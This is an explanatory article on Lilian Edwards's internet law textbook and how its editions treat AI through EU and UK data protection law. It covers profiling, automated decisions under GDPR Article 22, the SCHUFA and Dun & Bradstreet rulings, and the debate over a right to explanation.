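# Lilian Edwards's textbook "Law, Policy and the Internet" and its treatment of AI

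## What is the book, and where does AI appear in it?

*Law, Policy and the Internet* is a textbook on the internet law of the United Kingdom and the European Union. Hart Publishing, a law imprint of Bloomsbury, published the first edition in late 2018 and scheduled the second for September 2026. The book covers the law on what people, companies and states do online, from privacy and censorship to electronic contracts and cybercrime. The first edition discusses artificial intelligence as part of the law on personal information, mainly in one chapter, while the second has several chapters devoted to it.

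Lilian Edwards edited the first edition alone and wrote four of its chapters. She has taught internet law since 1996 and worked on law and AI since 1985, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*, and is now an emerita professor there. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University and Lachlan Urquhart of the University of Edinburgh joined her as editors for the second edition.

The publisher describes Edwards's *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2019) on its cover as a book for students, practitioners and businesses. It adds that the contributors analyse policy as well as law because internet regulation is "increasingly intermixed with technology, economics and politics", which is the closest the cover comes to explaining the word "policy" in the title. A chapter may therefore discuss proposed laws. Edwards's chapter on online tracking, for instance, covers both the rules in force and a draft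 EU regulation on privacy in electronic communications.

### The series

The book's predecessor, *Law and the Internet*, grew out of a 1997 conference in Edinburgh, whose papers Edwards and Charlotte Waelde turned into thirteen essays. McIntyre, who wrote the censorship chapter in the 2019 edition, recalled in a *Book Review* (2007) of a later volume that the subject was so new to lawyers that contributors had to explain the internet itself and give advice on setting up a legal website. For the second edition, in 2000, the editors kept only four essays and added ten. New British statutes and EU directives had appeared since the first edition, and the editors compared the regulation of e-commerce to "constant and frantic Brownian motion".

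Reviewers disagree about the subtitles of those two early editions. Edwards and Waelde's 1997 edition was almost certainly subtitled *Regulating Cyberspace* and their 2000 edition *A Framework for Electronic Commerce*. The Texas A&M University library catalogue lists these subtitles, and McIntyre and Walsh (2003), the latter in a review of *Law & the Internet*, give the same ones. Leith (2009), in a review of *Law and the Internet*, gave both editions the subtitle "a framework for electronic commerce". Katz (2009), in *Book review*, gave the 1997 edition the subtitle "a Foundation for Electronic Commerce", which also appears in a German bookseller's record of that edition. It may have been a working title that Hart announced to the trade and then dropped, though this is a guess.

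Dickie (2001), reviewing the 2000 edition of *Law and the Internet*, saw its unifying theme as the need for new kinds of regulation to protect the individual in a global electronic marketplace. He read Edwards's own chapters, on libel, pornography and junk email, as part of that theme, because she argued that national law was a poor tool against all three. Dickie also liked the mix of legal, technical and policy material, so the book covered policy well before "policy" was added to its title.

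Edwards edited the next volume, *The New Legal Framework for E-Commerce in Europe* (2005), without Waelde. McIntyre counted it as the third in Hart's series, but its scope is narrower. It concentrates on the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive, which, among other things, limits internet companies' liability for what their users post, and on how the UK had implemented it. Edwards said she chose this focus because little had been published on the directive since the member states passed their own laws under it.

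The third edition of *Law and the Internet* appeared in 2009, without a subtitle and, by Leith's estimate, at twice the length. Leith counted 21 chapters and Katz 22, probably because the opening essay on governance has no number. Both thought well of the book. Leith's students had cited the series for years, and his library's copies of the second edition were falling apart. He asked only for a section on employment law. Katz found the chapters good but almost entirely disconnected, since some were plain textbook summaries and others were academic papers with a case to argue. He complained that one contributor spent six of 32 pages on whether an open-source software licence is a contract. He did not think the unevenness mattered much, because hardly anyone reads such a book from beginning to end. Katz was writing for open-source lawyers and examined only three chapters closely. Neither he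 nor Leith discussed the chapters on privacy and profiling, from which the later treatment of AI developed.

Hart published Edwards's *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2018), the successor to *Law and the Internet*, on 29 November 2018, according to Newcastle's record. The printed copyright year is 2019, so both dates are in circulation. A biography on Design Informatics' *Every-Body* page counts the book as the fourth edition of *Law and the Internet*, but Hart restarted the numbering, which makes Edwards, Goanta and Urquhart's *Law, Policy, and the Internet* (2026) the second edition. The 2026 title adds a comma after "Policy". An advance notice gave July as its publication month, and a later bookseller's listing moved it to 17 September. On 21 September, Edinburgh Law School's *News and Events* carried a headline about Urquhart's co-editorship.

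### What the 2019 edition contains

The contents pages of Edwards's *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2019) divide thirteen chapters among three parts.

| Part | Chapter, by subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| I. Regulation and Infrastructure | 1. Whether and how to regulate the internet | Andres Guadamuz |
| | 2. Net neutrality, the principle that network operators treat all traffic alike | Chris Marsden |
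| II. Privacy, Data Protection and Surveillance | 3. The meaning of privacy, as a human right and in national law | Lilian Edwards |
| | 4. The EU's new data protection regulation | Lilian Edwards |
| | 5. Online tracking, profiling and machine learning | Lilian Edwards |
| | 6. The UK's surveillance statute of 2016, set against human rights law | Nóra Ni Loideain |
| | 7. Laws on keeping records of people's communications | Eleni Kosta |
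| | 8. Privacy and press freedom between 2004 and 2018 | Lachlan Urquhart |
| III. Online Intermediaries, e-Commerce and Cybercrime | 9. The growing liability of online platforms | Lilian Edwards |
| | 10. British internet censorship and European standards | TJ McIntyre |
| | 11. Electronic contracts | Francis Davey |
| | 12. Digital money and payments, including Bitcoin | Francis Davey |
| | 13. Computer crime, security and the law's response | Lachlan Urquhart |

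*Internet regulation* (Guadamuz, 2018) opens with an old dispute between people who think the internet is a free space that nobody can or should regulate and people who think state surveillance already controls it completely. Most of what follows is more specific. Edwards's four chapters take up about 150 of the book's 416 pages of main text. She deals with machine learning in chapter 5, which is the longest of all at 46 pages and is subtitled "From Spam and Cookies to Big Data, Machine Learning and Profiling".

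A few terms help explain how AI comes into a chapter on data protection. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a medical record or a browsing history that a company can tie to one customer. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the legal duties. Those duties come chiefly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR, as Edwards explained it in Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025), an organisation should have a reason for collecting data, should keep them accurate, and should not use them for another purpose or store them for ever. She thought ordinary people designing rules from scratch would arrive at something similar.

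The book came out while Britain was still in the EU. After Brexit, Britain kept the GDPR as part of its own law and has since amended it, so the British and European versions share a structure but differ in some details. UK and EU law now differ more on AI. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their use and risk. The UK decided against a similar statute, which frustrated Edwards at the time because British companies that sell AI in Europe have to comply with the Act anyway.

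None of this AI legislation existed in 2018, but people were already using machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify. Training such software on data about identifiable people counts as processing personal data, so the GDPR applies even though it was not written as a law about AI. Data protection was therefore a natural place for a textbook published that year to cover AI.

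In the fifth chapter, *Data Protection and e-Privacy*, Edwards (2018) examines how companies track, profile and target people, online and increasingly offline. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. She works through the European law on spam, cookies, behavioural advertising (advertisements chosen by what someone has done online), machine learning and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). Towards the end she looks for protections that rely less on consent and are less prone to a "transparency fallacy", her term for the mistaken belief that giving people information or explanations protects them. She thus treats machine learning as one of several techniques of commercial surveillance, which is narrower than what most readers now understand by AI. Readers of the 2019 edition are unlikely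 to find a discussion of the safety of AI systems in general under this heading.

Timing also limited the book. According to Newcastle's record, it was accepted on 2 April 2018, some weeks before the GDPR began to apply. The contributors could therefore draw on the text of the regulation, but on little if any practice under it.

This edition has at least one full review, Costello's four-page *Law, Policy and the Internet, by Lilian Edwards* (2019) in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. In the sentences Hart chose for publicity, Costello calls the book a coherent explanation of current law and expects readers to welcome its treatment of the GDPR. The trade listing for Edwards's *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2018) also includes two university endorsements. One, from Ankara, credits the book with helping discussions of electronic contracts and data protection, and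 the other, from Lagos, recommends it as background reading for teaching and research. Machine learning does not come up in any of these quotes. Publishers choose favourable quotes, so these are better evidence that people taught from the book than of its quality.

### Where the robots are

No chapter of the 2019 edition has AI or robots in its title, though Edwards had already written about robots elsewhere. In 2017 she co-wrote two articles on them in the journal *Connection Science*. "Principles of robotics", written with thirteen others, is about regulating robots in the real world. "I spy with my little sensor", written with Burkhard Schafer, a legal theorist at Edinburgh, is about how robots should handle the data they gather.

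Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja's collection *Future Law* (2021) also discusses robots. Its contributors use films and television to think about technologies that the law has not caught up with. In the part on autonomous technologies, Andrew Katz and Michaela MacDonald compare autonomous software agents with slaves in Roman law, and Catherine Easton surveys the law on self-driving vehicles. Edwards's own contributions are the introduction, written with her co-editors, and a chapter with Edina Harbinja on "post-mortem avatars", digital imitations of the dead. The 2017 articles are a better source for Edwards's own views on robots.

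### From junk mail to AI regulation

The textbook's AI material has a different origin, Edwards's chapter on junk email in the 2000 edition of *Law and the Internet*. She built on that chapter in "Canning the spam and cutting the cookies", written for the 2005 volume. By McIntyre's account, she asked there whether existing law could cope with newer sources of data: radio-frequency tags in objects, records of communications traffic, and people's locations. She also considered whether technology, such as filters and privacy-enhancing software, might protect people better than legal rules. She was still asking that question in 2018, when she ended chapter 5 by looking for solutions in both code and law.

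By 2009 the subject took up two chapters. Edwards wrote one alone, on direct marketing, and the other with Hatcher, *Consumer privacy law 2* (2009), on data collection, profiling and targeting. In 2019 she covered spam, cookies and profiling in a single chapter again and added big data and machine learning. The wording changed from "consumer privacy" to "data protection", and machine learning appeared in a chapter title for the first time.

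The editors of the 2026 edition again divide the subject. Jiahong Chen of the University of Leeds covers profiling and advertising technology, and Edwards and Urquhart write a chapter called "AI Regulation". Edwards still covers data protection. In the publisher's advance contents list, that chapter is called "Privacy and Data Protection" and she is its only author, but on the University of Glasgow's *Professor Lilian Edwards* page it is called "Data protection law, the GDPR and artificial intelligence" and Zihao Li is the second author.

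## How does the 2019 edition apply data protection law to profiling and machine learning?

Edwards covers profiling in the last of three chapters that build on one another. In the first, *Privacy and Data Protection 1* (2018), she begins by asking what privacy is and treats it as a human right, a matter of national law and a global problem. She introduces the GDPR in the second, the 42-page *Data Protection* (2018). In the third, chapter 5, she applies the GDPR to tracking and machine learning, together with the ePrivacy rules, which are the EU rules on cookies, spam and confidential communications and their UK version.

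This order suits the law. The right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, so a person cannot take a private company to the human rights court in Strasbourg over its use of her data. The GDPR puts duties on the company itself. Its few articles on profiling depend on general rules that a reader needs to know first. For example, a controller must have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, such as consent, a contract with the person, or its own "legitimate interests" where the person's interests do not override them.

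An invented example, not Edwards's own, helps show how the rules fit together. A woman applies for a loan on a lender's website, and the lender asks a scoring firm about her. The firm has bought records of her browsing, and its software gives her 35 out of 100. The lender's software rejects everyone who scores below 40, so it turns her down within seconds, and no employee sees the application.

### Collecting the browsing data

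The firm's records begin with tracking. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) uses "tracking" to mean joining data across contexts. In this sense, a company tracks someone when it connects her visits to a bookshop's website with her search terms and her reading on a parliament's website, but the bookshop does not track her by recording what she looks at on its own site.

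Companies have usually made that connection with cookies. In *Canning the Spam and Cutting the Cookies*, Edwards described these as small text files that websites place on users' computers, usually without their consent or knowledge. Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive governs cookies, and *The interplay of GDPR and e-Privacy Directive* identifies it as the source of the consent pop-ups on websites. At first the directive only required a site to inform users and let them refuse. Since a 2009 amendment, anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, has needed the user's consent first. Consent is not needed for what is technically necessary to transmit a communication or strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for, such as a shopping basket. Advertising cookies fall under neither exception, so they require consent.

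In the loan case, the websites that the applicant visited and the advertising companies whose cookies they carried must get her consent. The scoring firm placed no cookie, but it still needs its own legal ground under the GDPR for processing the records. If it relies on her consent, that consent has to cover specific purposes. Clicking "accept" to advertising on a recipe site would be unlikely to cover credit scoring.

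In 2018 it was unclear what counted as valid consent to cookies. Many sites used pre-ticked boxes or treated continued scrolling as consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out pre-ticked boxes in 2019, in a case about the German lottery site Planet49. It also held that the cookie rule applies whether or not the information on the device is personal data.

The same article covers connected devices because it applies to "terminal equipment", not only computers. If the scoring firm also buys viewing records from a television manufacturer, the manufacturer needs the viewer's consent before reading them from her television, unless an exception applies. In 2018, consent was hard to obtain in practice because many such devices have no screen on which to ask for it. It was also uncertain how far the article covered signals that a device emits by itself, such as those a shop can use to track phones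 around its aisles.

The rules on spam matter if the lender rejects the applicant and then wants to sell her something else. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company may not send marketing email to an individual without her prior consent. legalguide.ie's *Spam & Cookies* gives the Irish version, which also covers fax and automated calling machines. But a company may email its own customers about similar products if it gave them a chance to opt out when it collected their addresses and does so again in every message. The UK regulations extend this exception to people who have only negotiated for a product. A British lender could therefore argue that it may email a rejected applicant about another loan.

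In 2005, Edwards doubted that data protection law was a good way to fight spam. Spam had grown from 7% of email in April 2001 to at least half of EU email traffic in January 2004, and an estimated 90% or more of the spam circulating in Europe came from outside it. She argued that data protection law encourages responsible businesses to comply but does little to punish people who ignore it. In Britain, the usual maximum fine for defying the regulator's order was then £5,000. The law also protected only living people, not businesses, although small businesses suffered from spam as much as anyone. The UK's 2003 regulations only partly filled that gap.

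Chapter 5 also examines a law that never came into force. In January 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive, supported by its *Impact Assessment* (2017). A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national versions. The draft covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies, had a specific rule for signals that devices emit, and would have let people give or refuse consent through their browser settings. A reader in 2018 had good reason to learn it, since the Commission had wanted it to start on the same day as the GDPR. The member states and the European Parliament never agreed on a text, and the Commission gave up on the proposal in 2025, so the 2002 directive is still in force.

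### Building the score

The scoring firm then has to turn the data into a number. It might use machine learning on the records of 100,000 past borrowers to find which browsing habits went with missed repayments, then compare the applicant's habits with those of the past borrowers. The firm assumes that people who are alike in some respects will behave alike in others. Credit scorers made the same assumption before machine learning.

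The definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR depends on whether the processing serves "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". These aspects include economic situation, reliability, behaviour and movements. Scoring the applicant clearly fits the definition. Training the model fits less well, because the firm is looking for patterns rather than evaluating any particular borrower, but the firm is still processing the borrowers' personal data and needs a legal ground for that. The definition applies whatever the technique, so a firm that adds up points by hand-written rules in a computer program is profiling just as much as one that uses a neural network.

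Profiling is not unlawful in itself, but the scoring firm, as controller, must follow the GDPR's general principles, and several are difficult for it to meet. Records collected to sell shoes are now used to decide who gets credit, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on using data for new purposes. The firm may use only the data necessary for its purpose, but machine learning tends to work better with more data. The applicant's profile may also be inaccurate if she shares her laptop with a brother who gambles, because his browsing may be recorded as hers.

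Article 21 gives her a right to object. If the firm relies on its legitimate interests, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and it must then stop unless it can show "compelling" grounds that override hers. The GDPR does not define "compelling", and in 2018 there was hardly any practice to show how it would be applied. Her right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so she need not give a reason, and the company must stop both the marketing and any related profiling. If the firm relies on her consent instead, she can withdraw it at any time. None of these rights reverses a rejection the lender has already issued, and to object in time she would have to know that the scoring firm existed.

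Behavioural advertising, which the chapter also covers, falls under both this right and the cookie rule. In 2018, an advertising company could arguably rely on legitimate interests to justify its profiles. That argument has been much weaker since 2023, when the Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

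### Rejecting the application

Article 22 is the rule closest to what most people would call AI regulation. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by national or EU law, or made with her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

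The article covers the lender's rejection, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Much else was uncertain when Edwards was writing, and most of the available guidance came from the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national data protection regulators. It published a draft in October 2017 and the final *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) the following February, two months before the publisher accepted the book.

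Lawyers first disagreed over whether Article 22 was a right or a prohibition. The Article 29 Working Party's draft treated it as a prohibition. *Article 29 WP draft on Automated Processing* (2017), from Jisc, which runs the British universities' network, objected that this reversed every earlier interpretation its author had found. Earlier readers, including the Working Party itself in 2014, had understood the article as letting individuals ask for a human review. Hogan Lovells' *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* called the draft a "curve ball". The wording favours the objectors, since the article, like the right to object, begins with "The data subject shall have the right". If the article is only a right, a lender can reject applicants automatically and wait for complaints, whereas under a prohibition it must be able to point to an exception before it rejects anyone. The Working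 Party kept the prohibition in its final version.

"Solely" was hard to interpret too. Suppose the lender hires a clerk who sees the 35 and presses "reject". The regulators said that a token gesture does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, argued that the reviewer must also understand how profiling goes wrong, and that the system must be open enough for someone to interpret and audit it. It added that with machine learning a reviewer often cannot consider all the input and output data, and that doing so would not prove meaningful involvement anyway. Privacy International's view is better for a score built from thousands of page visits, because a clerk with the authority to overrule a 35 has no reason to do so if she cannot tell where it came from.

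It was also unclear whether showing someone an advertisement could be a "significant" decision. The regulators thought it usually was not, but could be if, for example, a company used its knowledge that people were in financial trouble to show them high-interest loans. Veale and Edwards (2018), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, welcomed the attention to advertising and bias, but thought the regulators' draft at times made or extended rules more than it interpreted them. They also found the draft confusing on children. The GDPR's preamble rules out significant automated decisions about a child, but Article 22 does not mention children. Courts use a preamble to interpret the law but do not treat it as binding, so regulators could not simply enforce it.

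### Who made the decision?

In 2018, the scoring firm had the strongest argument of all for avoiding Article 22 of the GDPR. It only sold a score, and the lender decided how to use it, so any duty under Article 22 would fall on the lender.

A German woman, called OQ in court papers, was already testing this argument. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse on 18 October 2018, six weeks before Hart published the book. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, she appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether a score can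 itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

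The Court added that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no information about the logic of the score. The bank would owe her that information but would not have it. Companies could therefore escape the article by dividing the work between them. The Court also settled the older dispute, holding that Article 22 "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that individuals do not have to invoke it.

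In the loan case, both companies now have to comply in the EU. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty falls on the scoring firm "rather than just on the lender". The lender may argue that automatic rejection is necessary for a contract, but regulators read "necessary" narrowly, and a lender that could employ someone to review applications will struggle to meet that test. The scoring firm has no contract with the applicant, so it would have to rely on the lender's contract, obtain her explicit consent, or find a national law that permits the scoring.

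The question of whether such a law existed also arose in SCHUFA. The German court doubted that the national provision on scoring was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden on this point. The Court of Justice held that even where a national law authorises scoring, the scoring must also satisfy the GDPR's general principles and have a legal ground.

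The judgment leaves a gap because it depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, and the case before the Court was clear on that point. A bank that treats a score as one factor among ten may fall outside the ruling, and the scoring firm may have no way of knowing how its clients use its scores.

### The UK since 2025

The UK has moved in the other direction. Court of Justice judgments given since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account, so SCHUFA was only persuasive there. The British law firm TLT nonetheless warned in *SCHUFA case* of potentially significant effects on credit agencies and lenders. Parliament then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They took effect in February 2026.

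Under the new articles, a British lender may make significant decisions automatically on any ordinary legal ground except one new category of "recognised" legitimate interests, if the decision does not rely on sensitive data. Such decisions were previously prohibited with exceptions, but the lender no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the applicant explicitly agreed. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

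The old restriction survives in substance for sensitive data. This may matter more for the invented scoring firm than for an ordinary credit agency, because browsing records very often reveal a person's health or politics, while repayment records rarely do. The permissive rule may not cover a lender that relies on a score made from visits to a cancer forum or a trade union's website.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires controllers to consider how far profiling produced the result. That makes it harder to count a clerk who presses "reject" as meaningful human involvement. The Act does not settle whether a score is a decision, so a British court may or may not follow SCHUFA.

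The changes to the cookie rules are smaller. If a site informs visitors and lets them object, it may now use some cookies without consent, such as those that gather statistics on the site's use or remember a visitor's display preferences. Advertising cookies still need consent, as would cookies that feed a credit score. The Act raised the maximum fine under the ePrivacy rules to the GDPR's level, £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which partly addresses Edwards's earlier complaint about penalties.

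### The EU's unfinished changes

The EU may also loosen its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. In *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo (2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws together. One proposal would allow Article 22's contract exception to apply even if a human could have taken the decision, which would remove the main obstacle for the lender in the loan case.

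Another would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person behind it. Advertising companies, which often hold a cookie number but no name, had much to gain. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change from its negotiating position of 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would also allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with new safeguards, and would clarify the legal ground for using personal data in such training. Both provisions could affect scoring firms.

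The Council's text would also let sites measure their audiences and secure users' devices without consent. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports two further exemptions for advertising: measuring ads matched to a page rather than a person, and limiting how often someone sees the same ad. If a visitor refused cookies, the site would have to wait four months before asking again. The Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, so negotiations between the two could not begin, and the existing GDPR and ePrivacy Directive still apply.

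### Using the chapter now

A student of EU law can still learn from a 2018 account what profiling is, when a controller may process data, how the right to object works and why advertising cookies need consent, since none of those provisions has changed. The text of Article 22 is also the same, but she needs to read the SCHUFA judgment alongside it, particularly for cases where one company makes a prediction and another acts on it. The discussion of the draft ePrivacy Regulation is now history, but it is useful background to the Omnibus, in which the Commission has returned to some of the same cookie problems.

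More of the material is out of date for a student of UK law. The definition of profiling and the right to object still hold, and the cookie rule mostly does, but accounts of Article 22 from 2018 no longer describe current UK law. The current rules are in Articles 22A to 22D, on which there are few decisions so far.

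## Why does Edwards doubt consent and explanation, and what does she propose instead?

Most of the GDPR's protections against profiling depend on individuals to consent, object or contest, so people need to find out what a company is doing and have time to respond. At the end of chapter 5, Edwards looks for alternatives and pays particular attention to personal data containers and distributed machine learning, ways of analysing people's data without first gathering it all in one place.

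Edwards explained her doubts about consent and explanations at length in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), an article she wrote with Michael Veale, then a doctoral student at University College London. They argued that a right to an explanation was likely to fail people in much the same way as consent had.

### Consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Online, people usually give it by ticking a box next to a link to a privacy policy. They cannot negotiate the terms, and Edwards and Veale saw little evidence that most people read or understand them. Even a careful reader will find it hard to weigh a remote and uncertain harm against a service she wants today. She may not feel free to refuse an employer or an insurer, and the policy may change later. In a 2015 EU survey that the article cites, 31% of people felt they had no control over the data they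 provided online, and another 50% felt only partial control.

Machine learning makes informed consent harder still, because a company can infer things that nobody told it. A customer who lets a shop record her purchases can hardly foresee what the shop will infer from them. The article's example is the American supermarket Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were probably pregnant. In a magazine story that has since become an urban legend, Target sent pregnancy offers to a teenager before her father knew she was pregnant.

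The GDPR tightened the rules on consent by requiring controllers to be able to prove they obtained it, and to ask for it in plain language and separately from other terms. Edwards and Veale expected little from these changes unless regulators were willing to bring expensive cases against companies such as Google and Facebook. The courts have since been strict about consent, for instance in Planet49, but making people tick the box themselves does not help them understand the policy.

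### The transparency fallacy

The idea of a transparency fallacy, in which people mistake information for protection, had precedents. Privacy scholars already spoke of a "notice and choice fallacy" about consent, and David Heald, who studied disclosure by governments, had written of a "transparency illusion". Edwards and Veale applied the idea to machine learning, arguing that most people have too little time, money and expertise to use an explanation. They thought the problem was in some ways worse than with consent, because the explanation might not be good enough to help even someone who had all three.

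The following year, in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) called the fallacy "an illusion of remedy". By then they thought useful explanations were more technically feasible than people commonly believed, but that this made the fallacy worse. Presumably a convincing explanation makes it easier for lawmakers to think they have solved the problem.

Often people do not want an explanation. Mario Costeja González, who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014, wanted the search engine to stop showing an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid, and had no apparent interest in why Google ranked it so highly. Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare. Such decisions are common and serious, so the argument works better as a warning against relying on explanations than as a case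 against them. Edwards and Veale also pointed out that people manage without explanations elsewhere. Few house buyers understand the legal work their solicitor does, but they can rely on her degree, her professional body and her insurance.

### Explaining a model and explaining a result

Suppose a letting agency uses machine learning to choose tenants. It could give everyone the same explanation of the whole model by publishing what the software is for, which past tenancies it was trained on, how often it is right, and which factors count most on average. Edwards and Veale called this a model-centric explanation. A subject-centric explanation starts from one applicant's data. The agency might tell her what change would have reversed the result, which past tenants she most resembles, what sort of people got the same result, or how often the software is wrong about people like her.

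A rejected applicant may learn very little from an explanation of the whole model. She might learn that income matters most on average, even though it played no part in her own rejection. An explanation of her own result is more useful if it is simple, for example that she would have passed with another £150 a month. But a model may combine so many factors that no short statement is accurate. LinkedIn reported in 2014 that it held over 100,000 variables on each user for machine learning. Some data of this kind, such as how long someone takes to click, have no obvious meaning to people even when they are useful for prediction.

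The people who most want an explanation may get the worst ones. Someone who thinks a result is wrong is more likely than average to be an unusual case. To explain a complex model simply, a programmer approximates it, and the approximation tends to fit typical people but not unusual ones. Edwards and Veale admitted that nobody had tested whether the people who ask for explanations are the ones the approximation fits badly, so this is only a plausible worry.

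Individual explanations also miss harms to groups. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney compared the Google advertisements that appeared beside 2,184 names associated with different racial groups. Names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up far more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than names associated with white people. She found this by testing the system from outside, and an explanation of any single advertisement would probably not have shown the pattern.

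Edwards and Veale did see uses for explanations. They liked interactive tools that let people change their details and watch the result change, because these tools help them learn how a system behaves. They also favoured explaining a model by querying it from outside and building a simpler imitation. A company can then explain its software without disclosing its inner workings, which weakens the usual trade-secrets objection.

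### Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, the controller must provide this information unprompted around the time it obtains the data, while Article 15 lets people ask for it later. Only the preamble, in a passage on Article 22, mentions an explanation of a decision already reached. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed in a short conference paper that the GDPR created a "right to explanation", and the press repeated the claim.

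In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the law offered only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished between how a system works in general and why it reached a specific decision. A credit agency can describe the kinds of data it uses and what lenders do with the score before it scores anyone, but it can normally say how it weighted one applicant's data only after scoring them. They read even Article 15 as requiring only the general description. An earlier draft of the GDPR had provided for explanations of specific decisions, and they thought the legislators had deliberately left this out of the binding text.

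Selbst and Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever one calls it. They argued that the information must mean something to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and proposed judging it by what it enables her to do, such as contest the decision or tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They set aside whether the technology could provide such explanations, because a company may not lawfully use a system that cannot meet the law's requirements.

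The drafting history better supports Wachter and colleagues, while the purpose of the law better supports Selbst and Powles, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Edwards and Veale took a middle position. They thought Article 15 could cover decisions already made, but they considered the preamble a weak basis for a right and expected companies to invoke trade secrecy.

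### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question for EU law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate. Its decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing more.

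The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Without an explanation, they could not properly use their right under Article 22 to contest the decision. The ruling rejects the reading of Wachter and colleagues and comes close to the practical test that Selbst and Powles proposed. A company must explain which data it used, and how, in terms the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula or describing every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result, which is one of the subject-centric explanations from the 2017 article. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why its real assessment differed from the score it sent her.

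Companies can no longer automatically refuse an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. The judgment binds other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

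The ruling concerns solely automated decisions. The GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases", which Edwards and Veale had read as leaving room for a wider right that also covers software that only assists a human. The Court did not decide whether that wider right exists. It is also unclear how far someone in CK's position can check that an explanation is true. An expert in Vienna had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them. Because such a list contains other people's data, a regulator or court would have to decide whether she may see it.

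The judgment addresses the legal objection to explanations better than the transparency fallacy. When the Court ruled, CK had waited more than five years since the Austrian decision to learn why she was refused a €10 contract, and few people would persist that long. The explanation would not get her the contract either. According to the expert, the data behind her score included her date of birth, address and sex, so she might learn only that she would have passed if she were older or lived elsewhere. She could do little with that as a customer, though a lawyer might find grounds for a discrimination claim.

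### Other tools in the GDPR

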